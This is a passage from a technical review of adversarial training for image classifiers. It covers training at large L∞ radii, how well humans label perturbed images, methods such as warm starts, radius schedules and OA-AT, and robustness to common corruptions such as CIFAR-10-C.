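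Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training attack made large radii harder to learn. It also brought the networks' labels closer to those people gave, but at large radii they still matched less often than an undefended network's did. A drop in robust accuracy can therefore be a good sign, if the network has stopped being robust to changes that should alter its label.

For the infeasibility argument, this means that a perturbation can change the true class without making training fail. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, training can succeed and produce a network that makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

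### Colour images

The evidence on colour images is more scattered. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which L∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and another in which perturbations of 32/255 gradually turned images of one class into another. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect.

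Whether a perturbation changes the class depends partly on the network used to compute it. Addepalli and colleagues observe that attacks on ordinarily trained networks mostly exploit features that people do not notice, so the image keeps its class. Attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add features of another class. In one of their examples, a frog attacked at 16/255 begins to look like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". At 32/255 the changes are obvious and often alter the class, and Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that radius irrelevant in practice.

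The radius at which an image changes class also seems to depend on its contrast. In the paper's CIFAR-10 and SVHN examples, low-contrast images change class at smaller radii, while high-contrast images stay recognisable even at large ones. Independent raters haven't tested this observation, but it is plausible because a change of 16 brightness steps can hide a pale bird against a pale sky much more easily than a black bird. A single radius can therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

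The distances measured by Yang and colleagues complicate the view that images like the deer-like frog cause the loss of clean accuracy at 16/255. At that radius, the balls around training images of different classes do not overlap, so the required labels do not conflict, though they are hard for a network to fit. Such images could still plausibly lower clean accuracy, because a network trained to ignore deer-like features on frogs has less evidence to use when classifying a real deer. Some training methods therefore require the original label less strictly on such images.

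Label changes also distort robust accuracy, which counts a network as wrong if it calls the deer-like frog a deer. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues prefer to test with Square and another gradient-free attack because these tend not to change the true class. Networks score higher against these attacks than against GAMA. But gradient-free attacks are also usually weaker, so the difference in scores does not show how many of the GAMA images changed class.

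### How well people do at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that perturbations of 8/255 are not always safe on CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues treat them as safe because they are too small to see. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and it classified 73.71% of the test images correctly against AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

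On average, the people were right about roughly 64% of the images that the network misclassified. If the people and GPT-4 would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest were unclear. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

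The 90% estimate of human accuracy is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled some of the images before any attack, so part of the ten-point shortfall comes from photographs that were already hard to recognise. The estimate may still be too high, because the attack targeted the network, and one designed to confuse people might lower their accuracy further.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and used them to predict that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. They take the match with the human estimate as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau. This is plausible, but both figures are uncertain, so the close agreement could be partly luck.

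More robust networks may make this problem worse. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. In earlier work on ordinary networks, such images fooled people only when viewing time was short. The difference in robustness may explain why perturbations at 8/255 looked harmless to Addepalli and colleagues, who attacked much less robust networks than the one Bartoldson and colleagues used.

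At 8/255, label changes affect at most a modest share of CIFAR-10 images. Even if all 727 invalid images had changed class, they would account for only about seven of the 26 points that the best network lost, so most of its errors were on images that people could still recognise.

### Why no single radius is right

Shrinking the radius does not solve the problem, because it also excludes harmless changes. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues show this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation all leave the fruit recognisable at an L∞ size of 240/255, while another perturbation of the same size changes the class. Any ball large enough to include the first three also includes the fourth. They conclude that perfect robust accuracy within an L_p ball may be "neither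 achievable nor desirable", and propose a perturbation set that extends further in some directions than in others.

Finding a perfect replacement for the ball would be as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance under which images of the same true class are always closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. Any practical perturbation set will therefore leave out some harmless changes or include some that change the class.

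## Methods that make larger radii trainable

Methods for training at larger radii address different causes of failure. Warm starts and radius schedules help networks that would otherwise stay near their random starting weights. Early-stopped attacks and per-image radii weaken the attack on images that the network cannot yet handle. Oracle-aligned training relaxes the required label when a perturbation may have changed an image's class. On MNIST, a warm start or a schedule allows training at a radius of 0.4 without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gains are smaller, and several methods mostly raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy.

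### Starting from a network trained at a smaller radius

Shaeiri and colleagues train a network at an ordinary radius and then continue for just five epochs at a larger one, which they call extended adversarial training. On MNIST, they also try a gradual version that starts at radius zero and adds 0.01 per epoch. The table gives their MNIST accuracies in percent, measured with 200-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
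|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 98 | 91 | 15 |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01 | 98 | 95 | 91 |

Both methods avoid the collapse at 0.4 and improve robustness at 0.3. The warm-started network is also more robust to L2 attacks, although its training included none. At an L2 radius of 5, its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 30% for the network trained only at 0.3.

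The starting network has to be robust already, since weights from clean training did not help. Shaeiri and colleagues found that the loss at the old radius stayed low along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. They infer that the extra training only has to search among networks that already withstand the smaller attack, which would explain why five extra epochs are enough.

On CIFAR-10, they started from a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255:

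| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Extending the training radius to 16/255 raises accuracy against attacks at that radius by 14 points but lowers clean accuracy by 12. If every input is either clean or attacked at 16/255, the network trained with the extended radius makes fewer errors only when attackers alter more than about 46% of the inputs.

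Extending the training to 32/255 is not worthwhile at any realistic rate of attack, because the resulting network gains only six points at 32/255 over the network extended to 16/255 and is worse everywhere else. It does learn something, since it scores above the 10% that a constant classifier would get on clean images. Better optimisation may not help much at this radius, because perturbations this large often change an image's class.

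The warm start itself may also contribute little to the improvement at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues reran extended training on a ResNet-18 and tuned every method to a clean accuracy of about 80%. They attacked the networks at 16/255 with GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Method | Clean | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.38 | 18.18 |
| PGD with warm start | 80.68 | 17.81 |
| AWP | 80.47 | 19.66 |
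| AWP with warm start | 80.18 | 20.04 |

At similar clean accuracy, the warm start changes the result by less than half a point. Shaeiri and colleagues report 32%, but their network gave up more clean accuracy and faced a different attack, so the two results do not conflict. The small difference suggests that on CIFAR-10 a warm start mainly moves a network along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The earlier comparison of PGD training at two radii also showed that a ResNet-18 can learn at 16/255 from random weights, so there is no collapse for the warm start to prevent there.

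### Raising the radius during training

Shaeiri and colleagues could not make the gradual version work on CIFAR-10. They tried linear and exponential schedules with various settings, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

Liu and colleagues had more success with schedules that raise the radius over a warm-up period and then hold it constant. If d is the current epoch and D the length of the warm-up, their cosine and linear schedules are

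$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

Both schedules clip the radius to the range from zero to the target. A negative $\varepsilon_{\min}$ therefore starts the warm-up with a period of clean training, and an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ above the target makes the radius reach the target before the warm-up ends. For example, with a target of 0.4, $\varepsilon_{\min}=-0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.5$, the linear schedule stays at zero for the first sixth of the warm-up and reaches 0.4 after five sixths. The cosine schedule stays at zero longer, for about 27% of the warm-up, but rises faster and reaches 0.4 after about 73%.

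Liu and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST for 100 epochs with a target radius of 0.4. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified. AutoPGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its step size automatically. Here it uses the cross-entropy loss.

| Radius during training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.56 | 10.86 | 15.18 | 19.58 |
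| Cosine schedule | 1.08 | 8.46 | 14.36 | 16.78 |
| Linear schedule | 1.06 | 8.79 | 13.91 | 17.05 |

Both schedules lower every error rate. The improvement against AutoPGD could be chance, because results for that attack vary by about 1.5 points between runs. Results against Square vary by less than half a point, so the gain of nearly three points there is much more reliable.

Square uses no gradients, yet it breaks more images than either gradient-based attack, so all three networks show some gradient masking. The scheduled networks score about 91% against 100-step PGD but 83% against Square. Shaeiri and colleagues also used PGD to measure the 90% robust accuracy of the warm-started MNIST network, so that figure may be too high. They ran gradient-free attacks as well and found no weakness, but a stronger gradient-free attack might still lower the figure.

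Other networks collapsed at a constant radius of 0.4, and the learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues tested constant learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 with the Adam optimiser. The schedules worked well over a wider part of this range than a constant radius did, because they sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Shaeiri and colleagues used Adam at 0.001, the top of this range, in their failed MNIST runs, and tried only higher rates when they searched for better settings.

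Other differences may have contributed. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 30, and their attack took 50 steps, compared with 20 in the basic set-up of Shaeiri and colleagues. The learning rate could also have caused the collapse that Sharma and Chen saw at 0.4, but they varied only the radius and the attack step, so their results cannot show whether it did.

Gradually raising the learning rate instead of the radius did not bring similar benefits, so radius schedules must do more than make the first updates smaller. Their success is also consistent with the explanation that training fails because large radii weaken the pull away from the starting weights. With a schedule, the network leaves the region around those weights while the radius is still small.

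On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tested schedules only at 8/255. For ResNet-18, the linear schedule lowered the error against AutoPGD from 57.26% to 55.69% and left the clean error almost unchanged. For VGG, it lowered the clean error from 28.25% to 23.56% but barely changed the robust error.

They also proposed a periodic version, which resets the radius and learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run, saves the network at the end of each period, and combines the three networks' predictions. For ResNet-18, this lowered the AutoPGD error to about 49.7%. The same procedure with a constant radius reached 50.29%, so most of the gain comes from combining networks.

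### Weaker attacks on difficult images

A full-strength attack can push an image far into the wrong class before the network has learned to recognise it. FAT avoids this by stopping the attack after a set number of misclassifications. Adversarial Training with Early Stopping (ATES), a method by Sitawarin and colleagues that Addepalli and colleagues describe, uses the size of the mistake instead. At each attack step it computes

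$$m=\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The attack stops once m exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it would stop as soon as the network misclassified the image. Both methods relax their stopping rule as training goes on, so the attacks get stronger. An image that resists the attack still faces all of its steps, even early in training.

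These methods recover clean accuracy but do not clearly improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the comparison tuned to about 80% clean accuracy, ATES scored 16.30% against AutoAttack at 16/255, and ordinary PGD training scored 17.00%. When trained at 16/255, FAT has about ten points more clean accuracy than PGD training but about four points less accuracy against GAMA at that radius. A developer who cares about accuracy on clean images may prefer FAT, but part of its gain in clean accuracy comes from training on weaker attacks.

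Another approach gives each image its own training radius. Balaji and colleagues proposed this in 2019, noting that the radius at which an image changes class varies between images. Gowal and colleagues view both adaptive radii and TRADES as ways to shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

MMA, another method of this type, has discouraging results. It adapts the radius to each image to maximise the distance between the images and the decision boundary, using smaller perturbations on difficult images. Wang and Liu list its CIFAR-10 results alongside those of PGD training with averaged weights. On WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network ten times the usual width, MMA reaches 87.80% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD with averaged weights reaches 87.66% and 52.65% respectively. Some of the figures come from earlier papers, so the set-ups may differ,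 but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than nine points. The method of Balaji and colleagues may choose its radii better, so these results are weak evidence about it.

Wang and Liu also measured how much an attack changed the logits of a PGD-trained ResNet-18. The logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that the network has learned too well to treat the clean and attacked versions of difficult images alike, and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. Many methods give difficult images special treatment on the opposite assumption, that the network has not yet learned this similarity.

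Another possible explanation for the measurement is that an image already close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in its logits to be misclassified, so successful attacks would tend to involve small changes. Still, the result makes it less likely that difficult images just need more of the same training.

Wang and Liu propose making the logits change smoothly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. They add a penalty for any difference between the logits at the path's midpoint and the average of the logits at its two ends. For PGD training of a ResNet-18 at 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00% and clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20%. Unlike the early-stopped attacks, it improved both figures, but the gains are small and were measured at the ordinary radius.

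### Oracle-aligned training

None of these methods distinguishes a difficult image from one that has changed class. Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), which Addepalli and colleagues developed for a radius of 16/255, tries to. The "oracle" is a person who labels the image. Labeling every attacked image by hand during training would be far too slow, so OA-AT uses attacks that tend either to change the class or to preserve it.

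Write f(x) for the class probabilities that the network gives to image x. For a maximum radius of 16/255, training runs like this:

1. For the first quarter of the epochs, attack at 4/255 with five steps. Then use ten steps and raise the radius steadily, so that it reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. While the radius is below 12/255, train much as in TRADES, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as the penalty.
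3. From 12/255 onwards, use every second batch to handle possible class changes. Find a perturbation $\hat\delta$ with PGD at a reference radius of at least 16/255, and clip it to the current radius to get a smaller perturbation $\tilde\delta$. Train the output on $x+\tilde\delta$ towards a mixed target:

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)$$

4. In the remaining batches, look for perturbations that fool the network but leave the image looking the same. The attack maximises

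$$L_{CE}(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and LPIPS is a distance between images computed from a network's internal activations. Train the output on the result towards f(x).

5. Before each update, shift the weights as in AWP, but compute the loss for this shift with a perturbation twice as large.

The weights α and λ increase during training. Suppose the network gives a clean image a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer. After the larger attack, it gives 30% for frog and 60% for deer. With α = 0.8, the mixed target for the smaller perturbation is 78% frog and 16% deer. The network still has to favour "frog", but it can respond to the deer-like features.

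The method's weakness is that it uses the network's own prediction in place of a person's. If a perturbation fools the network but would not fool a person, the mixed target partly reinforces the mistake. Addepalli and colleagues rely on the tendency of attacks on robust networks to add visible features of another class, and they use the mixed target only after the network has trained at radii up to 12/255. This makes the substitution more plausible but does not guarantee that it is right for any particular image.

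The LPIPS penalty also depends on the network used to compute it. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS distances could separate perturbations that change the class from those that preserve it when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with a standard AlexNet, an early image classifier. They therefore compute LPIPS with a running average of the weights of the network they are training, so they need no separate model. Gradient-free attacks would preserve the class more reliably, but they need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image.

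The table compares OA-AT with AWP, with values in percent. The smaller and larger test radii are 8/255 and 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255. The gradient-free column combines Square with Ray-S, another attack that tends to preserve an image's class.

| Data and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, smaller radius | Gradient-free, larger radius | AutoAttack, larger radius |
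|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 | 19.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 | 22.05 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 | 23.11 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 | 26.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 62.73 | 29.59 | 14.96 | 11.04 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 65.73 | 30.35 | 17.15 | 12.01 |
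| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | AWP | 91.91 | 75.72 | 35.49 | 30.31 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | OA-AT | 94.61 | 77.96 | 39.24 | 33.63 |

On CIFAR-10, OA-AT improves robustness at both radii while clean accuracy stays about the same. This is better evidence of progress than higher robust accuracy alone, since the warm start and the early-stopped attacks did not clearly improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. The gain over AWP is also larger on high-contrast images. Perturbations at these radii rarely change the true class of such images, so OA-AT seems to add robustness mostly where the prediction should stay the same. Training takes about as long as with AWP, a little over seven hours for a ResNet-18 on one GPU.

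Removing parts of the method gives a more complicated picture of why it works. These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OA-AT | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Without LPIPS penalty | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Without mixed target | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Without either | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |

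Removing the two parts of OA-AT designed for class changes raises accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points against GAMA and by almost a point against Square, so these parts do not explain why OA-AT is more robust than AWP at that radius. They add three points of clean accuracy and one point of robustness at 8/255. This fits their purpose, since they relax a requirement that forces the network to ignore useful features.

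Even without the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target, the network is far better than one trained with ordinary AWP at 16/255, which had a clean accuracy of 71.63% and an accuracy of 15.92% against GAMA at that radius. The rest of the method must account for this improvement. The remaining differences include the rising radius, an attack on the cross-entropy loss instead of the KL divergence, and the doubled perturbation in the weight step. Using the usual perturbation in the weight step lowers accuracy by 0.9 points at 8/255 but only 0.1 at 16/255. The table does not isolate the effect of the rising radius, but it shows that a radius schedule can be part of a successful method on CIFAR-10, where Shaeiri and colleagues could not make one work on its own.

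On a ResNet-18, plain PGD training at 16/255 reaches 26.73% accuracy against GAMA at that radius, four points more than OA-AT, but its clean accuracy is 64.93%, about 15 points less. It makes fewer errors overall than OA-AT only if attackers alter more than about 79% of the inputs.

### Training slightly above the test radius

OA-AT trains at radii up to 16/255 and also improves robustness at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training can also benefit from a radius above the test radius, but only if the increase is small. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at three radii and tested every network at 8/255, using attacks from AutoAttack and another strong attack. The last column gives results for training with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

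| Training radius | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 58.72 |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 58.77 |

Training with a 20% larger radius adds one point of robust accuracy, or about a third of a point with the extra images. Ten runs at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the one-point gain is probably real, but the gain with extra images is close to the variation between runs. TRADES reached 51.91% at a training radius of 8/255 and did not benefit in the same way from larger radii. Gowal and colleagues suggest this is because TRADES already balances robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

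Wang and Liu found an even worse trade-off when training at 10/255. The larger radius raised accuracy against AutoAttack by about 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by three to five points. At 16/255, plain PGD training produces a model that is less robust at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255.

### Results at 16/255 and above

Published results at 16/255 are hard to rank because researchers use different attacks and give up different amounts of clean accuracy. The table lists several CIFAR-10 results, in percent, in order of clean accuracy. The single-step results from 2026 are the most recent.

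| Training method | Network | Clean | Robust at 16/255 | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32 | 26.57 | AutoAttack | Addepalli and colleagues |
| OA-AT | ResNet-18 | 80.24 | 22.05 | AutoAttack | Addepalli and colleagues |
| PGD, 8/255 then 16/255 | ResNet-50 | 75 | 32 | 200-step PGD | Shaeiri and colleagues |
| SORA | Not stated | 67.66 | 27.12 | 10-step PGD | *SORA* |
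| PGD at 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 64.93 | 26.73 | GAMA | Addepalli and colleagues |
| N-FGSM | Not stated | 61.20 | 29.23 | 10-step PGD | *SORA* |

The PGD figures probably overstate robustness. GAMA figures are much closer to those from AutoAttack, differing by less than a point for OA-AT on ResNet-18. Plain PGD training at 16/255 would therefore probably score about 26% against AutoAttack, similar to OA-AT on the larger network but with clean accuracy 20 points lower. The PGD-trained network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* scored only 22.29%, so the result also depends on the network and the training set-up.

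Larger networks and more data greatly improve robust accuracy at 8/255. The best network that Gowal and colleagues trained has 70 layers and 267 million weights. It reached 57.20% accuracy against AutoAttack with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and 65.88% with extra unlabelled images. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 73.71% with a large network and hundreds of millions of mostly synthetic images.

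More images help only if they resemble the original data. When Gowal and colleagues increased the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points. With a million, it was slightly lower than with 500,000, perhaps because the added images were less likely to show one of the ten classes.

These data experiments used a radius of 8/255, so they do not show how much extra data would help at 16/255. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-34-10 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of OA-AT by 4.5 points at 16/255 and by 7.2 points at 8/255.

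Robustness to L∞ attacks also partly carries over to larger L2 radii. At an L2 radius of 1.0, the WideResNet trained with OA-AT scores 34.54% against AutoAttack, compared with 28.86% for AWP. At the usual radius of 0.5, the OA-AT network scores 64.08%. The 70-layer network of Gowal and colleagues, trained directly on L2 attacks without extra images, reached 74.50% at about that radius. Some of the ten-point difference comes from the larger network, but part of it is probably due to training OA-AT on L∞ attacks instead of L2.

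## Training for common corruptions

An L∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 3.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, while heavy fog has an L2 length of about 10. Corruptions such as fog are not chosen to fool the network, so robustness to them is usually measured by average performance. Adversarial training in a very small L_p ball improves this average a lot on CIFAR-10 but very little on ImageNet. Using corruption-like changes as the perturbation set brings larger gains, but mainly when much of the choice of corruption is random.

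### Average accuracy over a fixed list

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. They damaged ordinary test images in 15 ways, each at five severities. The corruptions are:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

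If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, corruption accuracy is

$$1-\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

Worst-case accuracy on the same list would count an image as correct only if the network classified all 75 damaged versions correctly. A network that always failed on one corruption would therefore have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but it would lose at most 6.7 percentage points of average accuracy.

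Papers on ImageNet often report the mean corruption error (mCE) instead. It divides the model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption and averages the results, so lower is better. A variant counts only the increase in error over clean images. Kireev and colleagues advise caution with this variant, because a classifier that always predicts the same class gets a perfect score of zero.

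### Small L_p balls

Kireev and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They mostly used one-step attacks and switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting. For each norm, they kept the radius with the best corruption accuracy. The table also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images. All values are percentages.

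| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞ adversarial | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 adversarial | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |

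L2 training raises corruption accuracy by almost nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on ImageNet-100. The calibration results differ in the same way. Rescaling a network's confidence by a single constant, fitted on clean images, improves calibration with little computation. After this rescaling, L2 training still roughly halves the calibration error on CIFAR-10, from 11.3% to 5.8%, but on ImageNet-100 the error is 6.5%, compared with 6.4% for standard training.

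The gain on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the radius. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, corruption accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. The next table gives accuracy in percent for L2 training, where radius 0 is standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
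| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

The radius of 0.1 is a compromise, because accuracy on impulse noise peaks at 0.5 while accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every radius, even 0.01. About two thirds of the average gain at 0.1 comes from the three noise corruptions.

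Kireev and colleagues chose these radii on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. When they chose again using four other corruptions, they got the same radius in every case but one, and in that case the test accuracy did not change. L2 training also raised the corruption accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 75.6% to 85.5%. The gain did not extend much to other kinds of change. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the L2-trained network scored 33.2%, the same as the standard one.

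### Why a radius of 0.1 can help against larger changes

The corruptions are far outside the ball used in training. Their average L2 lengths on CIFAR-10 range from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest change in brightness. All but the mildest defocus blur are more than ten times the training radius.

Kireev and colleagues draw on an argument by Ford and colleagues about Gaussian noise: moving the decision boundary away from the nearest adversarial input also moves it away from typical noisy ones. The arithmetic is easy for a linear classifier. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let the noise δ have standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values. Then

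$$\|\delta\|_2\approx\sigma\sqrt d,\qquad w^\top\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With σ = 0.05, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is far longer than the training radius, but it typically moves the image only 0.05 towards or away from the boundary. The rest runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. An image that withstands every L2 perturbation of length 0.1 is therefore two standard deviations from the boundary, and this noise changes its class only about 2% of the time.

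Networks are not linear, and the argument applies only to noise that is independent across pixels. It therefore fits the large gains on noise but doesn't cover blur or compression, where the gains are smaller, or fog and low contrast, where accuracy falls.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues found that training a network on noisy images can make it overfit to the amount of noise, though this method seems simpler than adversarial training as a way to withstand noise. They trained one network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 on every CIFAR-10 image, then measured its loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both cleaner and noisier images.

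This happens because Gaussian noise in high dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so training with one σ covers a thin shell around each image and leaves out the interior, including the image itself. Adversarial training searches the whole ball for the worst point, and the L2-trained network did not have this problem. The effect resembles catastrophic overfitting, though Kireev and colleagues leave open whether the two are related.

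Adding noise to only half of each batch largely fixes the problem. With the best σ for each scheme, this raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7% to 55.2% on ImageNet-100. Part of the problem remained on ImageNet-100, where the loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

Both improved results are better than L2 training's, but Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Without the three noise corruptions, training with noise on half the images and L2 training both average about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80% for standard training. L2 adversarial training thus does as well as noise training on the other corruptions, without using any of the test corruptions.

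### Adversarially trained networks that do worse

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, concluded by contrast that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to corruptions. They tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks from earlier work. The ResNet-50 had a corruption accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50, and the ResNet-152 had 35.0%, compared with 45.0%. The ResNet-152's accuracy on fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%. The ResNet-50 did improve on pixelation, from 44.8% to 53.4%, and slightly on JPEG compression.

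Kireev and colleagues point out that this and other earlier studies used published networks without tuning the radius. The clean accuracies support this explanation. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, about 15 points below the standard network, whereas the networks with tuned radii on ImageNet-100 lost at most 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, increasing the L2 radius from 0.5 to 1.0 turns a gain in corruption accuracy into a small loss.

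The radius does not explain everything, since tuning it brought almost no gain on ImageNet-100 and did not prevent the losses on fog and contrast. The data set seems to matter too. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary L∞ adversarial training lowered the average corruption error on CIFAR-10 from 29.4% to 23.6%, although clean accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. Rusak and colleagues are right that greater adversarial robustness does not reliably bring corruption robustness, but training at a small radius can still help, as it clearly does on CIFAR-10.

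### Learning the worst noise

Rusak and colleagues got much better results by training on noise. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images. The best noise level was σ = 0.5, far more than the levels that worked on CIFAR-10. Corruption accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

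They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that a small network, the generator, learns to produce. With f as the classifier and $p_\phi$ as the generator's noise distribution, the goal of this adversarial noise training (ANT) is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon$$

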